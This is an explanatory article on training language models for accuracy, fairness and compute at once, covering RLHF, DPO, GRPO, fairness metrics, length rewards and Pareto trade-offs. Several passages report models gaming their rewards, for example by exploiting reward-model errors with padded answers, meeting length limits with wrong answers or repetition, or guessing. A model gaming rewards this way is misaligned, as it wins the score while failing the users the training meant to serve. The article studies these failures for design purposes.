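# Multi-objective alignment of language models: training for accuracy, fairness and compute at once

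## What multi-objective alignment is

Multi-objective alignment means training one language model towards several goals that can conflict. Each goal, or objective, is stated as a quantity to raise or lower, such as the share of correct answers, the difference in accuracy between two groups of users, or the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in an answer. Developers often want a model to be accurate, treat users equally and use little compute. Improving one of these can worsen another, so there are usually several defensible compromises rather than a single best model. The field's vocabulary comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, and most of its training methods come from ones that developers first built for one goal at a time.

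### Training towards a single goal

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can imitate both good and bad writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. The model should be able to recognise the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers to questions about it. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then on judgements about which answers are better. From this point, the literature calls the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

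Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the judgements into a number. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give the picked answer the higher score by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the comparisons. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score difference is an estimated probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the estimate is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 lower, the estimate is 0.27 and the loss is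 1.31. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers therefore shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

The next step raises the policy's average reward and charges it for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

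Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the fine-tuned model that training started from), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers the policy produces. For example, an answer with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.07.

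Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, so a policy whose answers differ too much from them can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, whereas a policy trained without it might settle on one high-scoring reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a simpler intuition, that the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

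Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the reward model is dispensable. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Read backwards, this expresses the reward as $\beta$ times a log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the two answers share a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts that log-ratio into the reward model's loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly:

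$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are defined as before. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get larger corrections. DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm, in tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. The tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

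PPO also needs a value model, a further network about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer one should expect at each point. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with it. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the average score of those answers serves as the yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

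Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average. If a model attempts one maths problem eight times and gets two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability. When all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. Bay and Yearick (2026) develop this point at length in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO,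 and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

Worked examples in this literature sometimes calculate the standard deviation differently. Bay and Yearick divide by the group size $G$, so two answers scored 0 and 1 get advantages of ±1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides by $G-1$, which gives ±0.71 for the same two answers. For a fixed group size, the results differ by a constant factor.

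The original GRPO run drew 64 answers per question with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A trained reward model scored the answers. Current reasoning runs mostly use an automatic checker that compares final answers or executes tests. Some of them drop the KL penalty altogether, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), which does so with the stated aim of freer exploration. A reliable checker largely removes one of the two reasons for the penalty, which is that a trained reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. That reason applies again when a run adds a goal that only a trained model can score.

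### Why one reward falls short

A hypothetical assistant answers questions about tenancy law, and four in five of its users are native speakers of the language. Before training, it answers correctly 84% of the time for both native and non-native speakers, using about 600 tokens per answer. Its developers then train it with GRPO and a single reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Afterwards it is right 90% of the time for native speakers and 80% for non-native speakers, and its answers average 2,400 tokens.

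Training has raised overall accuracy, the only thing it measured, from 84% to 88%. But the smaller group, a fifth of users, now gets worse answers than before and trails the rest by 10 points, where previously there was no gap. Every answer also uses four times as many tokens. This happened without any malfunction, because a correct answer earns the same reward, and so the same advantage, whether it takes 300 tokens or 3,000, and the larger group's gain outweighs the smaller group's loss in the overall average.

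An obvious way to train for several objectives is to combine them into one reward, for example by adding a point for a correct answer and subtracting something for length and for unequal service. This is called scalarisation, and many developers do it. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise the usual method, in which an engineer guesses a formula, trains the model, looks at its behaviour, then adjusts the formula and retrains until the result is tolerable. The engineer tries only a few formulas, and may miss a much better compromise that a slightly different one would have produced. A single number also hides the reasons for a decision. If a household robot with one combined score breaks a vase, it can only report that the alternative was worth 3.451 less. With separate scores, it could report that swerving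 would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. Its owner could then disagree with the estimate or with the priority given to the dog.

Their most concrete evidence comes from a mechanical problem, engaging a wet clutch quickly but smoothly. One team trained a controller on a single combined reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several different reward formulas, and some of the resulting policies beat the original. Repeating this search for a language model would be much harder because retraining takes far more compute, but that does not make the first formula tried any better.

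Some researchers argue that one number can always represent several goals. This is true in principle if someone can specify the exact trade-offs before training, such as how many points of accuracy a shorter answer is worth, and if those trade-offs then stay fixed. Hayes and colleagues doubt that this often holds. People find such trade-offs hard to state and change their minds about them, and some preferences, such as fair outcomes for several parties, cannot be expressed as a weighted sum.

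Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, point to the "alignment tax" that OpenAI reported in 2022, where training language models for some desired behaviours made them perform worse on others. They add that when two objectives call for opposite changes to the parameters, there may be no update that improves both.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and weight vectors

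When there are several objectives, one result is better than another, or dominates it, if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other result dominates, so any result on it can be improved on one objective only by getting worse on another. The four models below are imaginary. Model A is the tenancy assistant after its training, and the group gap is the difference in accuracy between the two groups of users.

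| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Group gap in points (lower is better) | Tokens per answer (lower is better) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 10 | 2,400 | none |
| B | 84% | 5 | 1,500 | none |
| C | 80% | 6 | 600 | none |
| D | 82% | 7 | 1,950 | B |

Model D has a smaller gap and shorter answers than A and is more accurate than C, but B beats it on all three objectives, so nobody who cares only about these three has a reason to choose D. A, B and C form the front. Which models belong on it depends partly on which objectives the table includes. Without the token column, B would dominate C, whose only advantage over B is its shorter answers. The front also depends on which policies are compared. The formal definition compares every possible policy, whereas a table of trained models shows only the best that anyone has built so far.

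Dominance removes D but cannot choose among the other three. That takes a weight vector, a list of positive weights, one per objective, that sum to 1. Each weight states how much one unit of its objective adds to the total:

$$u = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_n V_n$$

Here $V_i$ is the result on objective $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $n$ is the number of objectives and $u$ is the combined score. Points of accuracy and tokens are not in comparable units, so we can first rescale each column from 0 for the worst of the four models to 1 for the best. With equal weights, B scores highest at 0.67, followed by C at 0.60 and A at 0.33. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy, 0.2 for the gap and 0.1 for tokens, A scores highest at 0.70, against 0.60 for B. With more weight on tokens (0.2, 0.2 and 0.6), C scores highest at 0.76. D does not score highest under any choice of positive weights.

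### History

Multi-objective methods are older than their use on language models. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) classified them by scalarisation function and type of policy, and the guide by Hayes and colleagues drew on examples such as reservoirs and wind farms. Work on language models was under way by 2023. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) traces two approaches to papers from that year. Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum of rewards in their work on fine-grained human feedback. In rewarded soups, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on different rewards and then averaged their parameters. Multi-objective versions of DPO followed in 2024. Much of this early work concerned subjective qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Since 2025 some projects have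 combined these with rewards that a program can check. Shen and colleagues, for example, worked on mathematics, human values and tutoring, where an answer should be both correct and engaging. Liu and colleagues describe a related practice of adding rewards for length or format to the accuracy reward and training on the sum with GRPO. Their list of the preferences that people now expect a model to meet includes efficiency and gender bias.

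### The decisions a practitioner faces

Training a model this way must begin with deciding what to measure, since an objective that nobody measures can get worse unnoticed, as the gap did in the tenancy example. Accuracy and compute can be measured on a single answer, by checking whether it is correct and how long it is, but fairness between groups can be measured only across many answers.

A developer can then combine the measurements by adding up the rewards with fixed weights, changing the weights during training, merging the parameter updates computed for each objective, or setting limits on some objectives and maximising the rest.

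Someone also has to decide how much weight each objective gets. Hayes and colleagues object to leaving this to engineers, who have to guess both what other people want and what effect the reward weights will have. They would gather people's preferences before anyone selects an algorithm. That seems right, because the preferences limit which methods are suitable. One policy is enough if the preferences are known and stable, but if they are unknown or changing, users need several policies to choose from or one model they can adjust.

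In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose eight criteria for judging the results of multi-objective alignment. The criteria include hypervolume (the volume of the region that a set of results dominates), the compute needed to train and to generate answers, and the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The researchers also found that systematic comparisons of the methods on language models were particularly lacking.

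## Turning accuracy, fairness and compute into training signals

### Accuracy

A training run can score an answer with a trained reward model or, if the correct result is known, check it with a program. In their GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues gave a maths answer 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. They scored code by the share of test cases it passed. They also tried a bug reward, which gave 1 to any program that ran without compilation or runtime errors. Adding it to a GRPO run cut the error rate on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 14.1% to 3.9%. The pass rate rose from 63.2% to 65.6%, but more answers exceeded the length limit.

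Each of these checks leaves something out. A faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number earns full reward, and a program that does nothing earns the bug reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about audio recordings. When it was rewarded only for its final answer, the model shortened its responses almost to nothing and stopped writing out its reasoning. It would have looked very efficient by token count. When the researchers also rewarded the reasoning but did not penalize length, the responses grew without limit.

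Many questions, such as how a tenant should word a complaint, have no reference answer. A learned reward model can score responses to them, including on qualities such as tone that no simple program can check. But a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that this made answers to open-ended tasks excessively long. The remedy was a penalty that let the answer grow only if the policy's preceding reasoning grew too. A policy could presumably avoid this penalty by padding both.

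A reward model can also rank answers correctly but misjudge how much better one is than another. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, treat getting this difference right as a separate requirement. It matters more when there are several objectives. For example, a length bonus of 0.5 for the worse of two answers reverses the ranking if the better one scores only 0.2 points higher, but not if it scores 2 points higher.

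### Three meanings of fairness

The most familiar meaning of fairness is equal outcomes across demographic groups, such as equal accuracy for native and non-native speakers in the tenancy example. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* that a classifier trained only to maximise overall accuracy correctly classified 90.4% of tweets by white authors and 84.5% of tweets by African American authors. The researchers inferred race from dialect, which they acknowledge is a weak proxy.

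Treating groups equally when their preferences differ is a separate problem, because there may be no correct answer. Suppose 80% of tenants prefer a blunt reply and 20% a cautious one. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives the blunt reply a 0.8 probability of being preferred, so it scores that reply 1.39 higher than the cautious one. If a language model starts out equally likely to give either reply, training it on this reward with a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ makes it $\exp(1.39/0.1)$, or about a million, times more likely to give the blunt one. The tenants who prefer the cautious reply would almost never get it, and closing an accuracy gap would not help them.

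Developers may also want to balance the objectives themselves. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) shift training effort towards the objectives with the most room to improve. Their objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity, each scored 0 or 1 by simple rules. None of these tracks results for a particular group of people, so a run could make equal progress on all three while the gap between native and non-native speakers widened.

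### Formal definitions

The standard definitions of group fairness come from work on classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the decision, $Y$ the truth, $S$ the person's group and $X$ everything else known about the case.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=b)$$

Equalised odds requires the same rate among cases whose true answer is the same, so that neither group suffers more false alarms or more misses:

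$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, S=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, S=b), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time. The decision should be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to the other group, with everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x,\, S=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{S\leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x,\, S=a)$$

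The dataset behind the toxic-speech example shows how these definitions conflict. According to Gupta and colleagues, its annotators labelled 96% of tweets in African American English as toxic, and 75% of those in Standard American English. The table compares two hypothetical filters on 100 tweets from each group.

| Filter | Dialect | Tweets removed | Toxic tweets removed | Harmless tweets removed |
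|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels exactly | African American | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the labels exactly | Standard American | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Removes 75 tweets per group | African American | 75% | 78% | 0% |
| Removes 75 tweets per group | Standard American | 75% | 100% | 0% |

The filter that follows the labels satisfies equalised odds but misses demographic parity by 21 points. The equal-removal filter satisfies demographic parity but leaves up 22% of the toxic tweets in one dialect and none in the other, so it fails equalised odds. These results don't establish which filter is fairer. Gupta and colleagues warn that the labels themselves may be biased, and if they are, a filter can satisfy equalised odds by reproducing the annotators' prejudice exactly. Testing for counterfactual fairness would require different data, such as the same message written in both dialects.

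Papers on language models adapt these definitions, sometimes so much that the name misleads. Choi and colleagues apply them to a reward model, and measure demographic parity as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{dp}} = \max_{i,j}\, \lvert q_i - q_j \rvert, \qquad q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_\phi(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \,\big|\, S=i\,\big]$$

where $p_\phi$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer a person actually preferred. This compares how well the reward model agrees with human choices in each group, which is closer to equal accuracy than to an equal rate of positive decisions. Their equalised odds makes the same comparison separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Their counterfactual fairness compares groups among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. It involves no hypothetical change of group, so a reward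 model could pass and still change its score when someone's name changes.

### Giving a single answer a fairness signal

Most of these definitions compare rates calculated over many answers, but training algorithms need a number for each answer. If the tenancy assistant gives a non-native speaker a wrong answer, only its answers to other people can show whether this is an ordinary mistake or part of a pattern.

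Subtracting the accuracy gap between native and non-native speakers from every reward has no effect under GRPO, because all the answers in a group go to the same user and so get the same penalty. A penalty of 0.1 lowers each reward and the group's average by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. Doubling the reward for correct answers to non-native speakers also has no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which doubles too. A fairness signal has to differ between answers to the same prompt, or be applied to the advantages after GRPO has calculated them.

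Developers can measure differences in how a model treats groups by asking the same question twice and changing only the group it names. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1, and answers to the other version of the question average 0.75. If training subtracts each answer's distance from that average, an answer scored 0.5 and an answer scored 1 both lose 0.25, so the policy can avoid the penalty by giving both groups the same mediocre reply. The method works better for prompts that mention a group than for differences between users, because swapping one nationality for another doesn't reproduce the way a non-native speaker writes. Sometimes the answers should differ, for instance if immigration status affects a tenant's rights.

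The developer can also compute the accuracy gap over a batch and convert it into credit for individual answers. Suppose a batch has 80 questions from native speakers, answered with 90% accuracy, and 20 from non-native speakers, answered with 80% accuracy. One more correct answer adds 1 point to overall accuracy, whoever asked the question. It also widens the gap by 1.25 points if the user is a native speaker, or narrows it by 5 points if not. If the objective is overall accuracy minus 0.2 times the gap, the extra correct answer adds 0.75 for a native speaker and 2 for a non-native speaker. The developer can multiply the advantages by those values.

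When the penalty weight on the accuracy gap exceeds 0.8, a correct answer to a native speaker lowers the reward, so training favors worse answers for the majority. The measured gap is also noisy because, with only 20 questions from non-native speakers, its standard error is nearly 10 points, about as large as the gap itself.

Gupta and colleagues faced a further obstacle because they trained classifiers directly on a loss, and a count of correct labels has no useful gradient. Their Group Accuracy Parity loss replaces the count with a smooth measure of error:

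$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAP}} = \big(\mathrm{WCE}_a - \mathrm{WCE}_b\big)^2$$

Here $\mathrm{WCE}$ is a group's weighted cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily and gives extra weight to the rarer label. They claim that minimising this loss also minimises the accuracy gap. That seems too strong, since they acknowledge that cross-entropy and accuracy don't correspond exactly. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it can use a count of correct answers.

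A developer can instead build the condition into the reward model. Choi and colleagues do this by limiting how much the reward model's agreement with human raters can differ between groups while they fit it. Each answer's score then reflects the condition, so the policy can be trained without group labels. But if the raters favour condescending answers for one group, a reward model that agrees with them equally well for every group still meets the limit.

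### Three meanings of compute

Tokens per answer is the usual measure of compute because tokens are easy to count, and for single answers it tracks waiting time well. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the GDPO team, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write shorter solutions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its answers shrank from 16,916 tokens to 3,551 and the time per question fell from 59 seconds to 12.4, both by a factor of 4.8. Token count tracks time less closely when a machine generates many answers at once. The trained model took 52 seconds to write 128 answers to a question, only about four times as long as it took to write one.

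The compute used for training is separate from the compute used to answer questions afterward. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the DLER recipe used 16 answers to each of 512 questions at each of 450 steps, or about 3.7 million answers of up to 4,000 tokens each. Training cut the average answer from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. If every training answer ran to the limit, the trained model would have to answer about 2.8 million questions to save as many tokens as those training answers contained. This estimate leaves out the compute used to update the parameters and to generate the answers that the recipe discards.

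A developer who wants to see several trade-offs before choosing one may need several training runs. If one run takes time $R$, Gupta and colleagues write the time for $K$ settings as $K \times R$. They instead train a single network that generates a classifier for any setting, which takes $c \times R$, with $c$ above 1 but far below $K$. The savings could be large for language models. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a separate policy for every point when they plotted accuracy against answer length in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, and the slowest run in each series took at least 576 GPU-hours.

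### Length rewards

Most training methods use a length reward to control the number of tokens per answer. The table shows the rewards that three correct answers to the same question would receive under the main kinds of length reward, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The settings are illustrative.

| Length reward | Reward for a correct answer | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
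| Hard cut-off | 1 if $n \le 4{,}000$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Graded penalty | $1 - 0.0001\,n$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Exact target in the prompt | $1 - 0.0003\,\lvert 3{,}000 - n\rvert$ | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Maximum in the prompt | $0.5 + 0.0003\,(3{,}000 - n)$, kept between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Relative to other correct answers | $1 - 0.2\,\sigma\big((n - \mathrm{mean})/\mathrm{std}\big)$ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

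A hard cut-off is the simplest way to limit answer length, and it reduces training compute because generation can stop at the limit. However, a model used to writing long answers earns almost no reward at first. Early in the DLER runs, all 16 answers to nearly half of the questions scored zero, so those questions provided no training signal. The researchers discarded them, along with any that the model always got right, and changed how they normalised the rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model then improved slightly on all five benchmarks while using 69% fewer tokens. By contrast, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with a small sampling limit barely shortened the answers.

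The training recipe may explain much of that difference. When Liu and colleagues tried four length penalties under the DLER recipe, each gave a different compromise between accuracy and length, and none was better than the others on both. Results in *SLAT* (2026) fit this pattern, with accuracy falling as answers got shorter. On one 7-billion-parameter maths model, a length cut-off gave 46.2% accuracy at 923 tokens. Scoring each answer's length relative to the shortest and longest in its group gave 45.7% at 617 tokens, and comparing it with the group's mean gave 43.9% at 515.

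A cut-off is easy to game when staying within the limit earns a separate reward. A short wrong answer then earns as much as a long correct one. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues saw a model reach the maximum score for length within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. This is one reason many developers give length rewards only to correct answers. Even then, a cut-off gives the model no reason to use less than the full allowance on an easy question.

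A graded penalty increases with every token, as in the formula that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives for the standard method. It is therefore largest on questions that need long answers. In its survey of reward designs, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which corrects for this by multiplying the penalty by the share of sampled answers that were correct. The penalty per token is then four times as large for a question the model always solves as for one it solves a quarter of the time.

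Guessing is the natural way to game a graded penalty. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a system that suggests search queries, notes that a short output may mean that the request was obvious or that the model ignored it and guessed something popular. Pressure for brevity can also shorten answers so much that accuracy falls sharply. When every sampled answer is correct, only length separates their rewards, and GRPO's normalisation gives two answers that differ by one token the same advantages as two that differ by a thousand. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model twice with a brevity bonus for correct answers, changing only the random seed. The model started at 88.8% accuracy and 5,553 tokens on a set of maths problems. One run ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens, the other at 59.6% and 591.

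A target in the prompt lets the user choose the length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to think for a given number of tokens and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token above or below it. The model missed its targets by about 3% on maths and by 20–40% on unfamiliar subjects. An exact target makes the model use the whole budget even if it needs less, and the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2* report points out that a model can fill the budget with repetition. Aggarwal and Welleck's other version treats the target as a maximum, which removes that incentive, and it often needed as little as half the tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) combined the two, training a Korean model for about 300 steps with exact targets, to teach it to control its length, and then for about 100 with maximum targets.

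*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) proposed comparing an answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same prompt, which adjusts for difficulty automatically. Answers of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens to a harder question would earn the same three rewards as in the table. However, unusual answers can distort the comparison. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) scores length on a scale from the shortest correct answer to the longest, so one short, lucky guess can set the lower end for all the others. One very long answer can make the differences between the short ones almost disappear. If four answers have 500, 700, 900 and 16,000 tokens, the three short ones are within 3% of each other on that scale. *ERR+* (2026) tries to prevent this by measuring distance from the average in standard deviations and squashing the result to between −1 and 1.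 But the long answer also inflates the standard deviation, and in this example the answers of 500 and 900 tokens are still only 0.04 apart.

Relative rewards also keep favouring shorter answers, because the average falls as the answers get shorter. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes only length above the median of the correct answers. That removes the reward for being exceptionally short, but the median can still gradually fall.

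Training a model to give somewhat shorter answers can raise its accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the Adaptive Length Penalty, and it scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME problems using about 6,600 tokens. The same model trained without a penalty scored 19.5% using over 12,000. However, a smaller model did about as well or slightly better without a penalty, and the researchers ran each penalty strength only once. When they sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one, its accuracy kept rising as answers grew longer. Developers who take a vote among many answers may therefore want longer answers than those who show each user a single one.

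## Combining objectives with fixed weights

### The weighted sum and its optimum

A developer who has one reward per objective can multiply each reward by a fixed weight, add the results and train on the total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, write this as the usual KL-penalised objective with a weighted sum where the single reward stood:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

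Here $r_i$ is the reward for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO carries over:

$$\pi^*_w(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The only change is that the exponential contains the weighted sum of rewards. The factor $Z_w(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) uses the same formula for a single training step, with the current policy in place of the starting model.

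Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, and $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns give each answer's probability after ideal training, for two choices of weights on accuracy and brevity.

| Answer | Starting probability | Accuracy reward | Brevity reward | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 29% | 1% |
| Short and correct | 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 71% | 49% |
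| Very short and wrong | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 50% |

When accuracy has most of the weight, the model learns to give the short correct answer and almost never gives the wrong one. Half of its answers are wrong when brevity has most of the weight, because the wrong answer scores almost as high as the short correct one (0.80 against 0.84) and was more common before training.

The ideal policy depends only on the ratio of each weight to $\beta$. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same policy as weights of 7 and 3 with $\beta = 1$. A developer who raises one weight without lowering the others therefore also lets the policy move further from the starting model. Without a KL penalty, as in some current training runs for reasoning, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer.

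With DPO, developers more often weight the losses than the rewards. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) describes this set-up: each objective has its own preference pairs and DPO loss, and training minimises the weighted sum of the losses. The optimum differs from that of a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose an answer scores 4 reward points more than its rival on one objective and 1 point less on another. Weighting the rewards equally gives the answer an advantage of 1.5 points. Weighting the DPO losses equally on the same pairs averages the two preference probabilities, 0.98 and 0.27, to give 0.63, which corresponds to an advantage of only about 0.5 points.

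### Why it is the default

A weighted sum needs one training run and a small change to the code that computes the reward. Everything after that, including the advantages and the parameter update, works as it does for a single objective. Methods that combine gradients need a separate backward pass for each objective, as Lu and Jiang point out.

Fixed weights are also the right choice when the objectives have known prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the market prices per kilo. For the tenancy service, if a wrong answer costs 50 cents of a caseworker's time and 1,000 tokens cost 1 cent, the reward should be 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens used. A one-point accuracy gap between native and non-native speakers has no known price, so its weight remains a judgement.

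### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

Papers that propose more elaborate methods usually say that fixed weights cannot reach every good compromise. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states that fixed weights find solutions only on the convex part of the Pareto front, where it bulges outwards. Lu and colleagues say that they "provably" fail on the rest, and *MGDA-Decoupled* makes the same claim for DPO. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds that in the worst case every choice of weights may produce a model that serves only one objective.

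This example uses three imaginary models, unrelated to those in the tenancy table. Each has one score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for brevity. The last three columns give each model's weighted total as the weight on accuracy rises.

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity | Total at 0.3 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
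| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

C is on the Pareto front of these three because it is briefer than A and more accurate than B, so neither dominates it. But C never has the highest weighted total. Its total is 0.45 whatever the weights, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.50. On a graph of accuracy against brevity, all results with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. As this line moves outwards, the last point it touches is A or B, whatever its slope, because C lies below the straight line joining them.

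A fourth option is to toss a coin for each question and let A answer on heads and B on tails. On average this scores (0.50, 0.50), which beats C on both objectives, so C was not on the front of all the systems the developer could have built. The survey makes the same argument with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where alternating or mixing the first two options beats the third.

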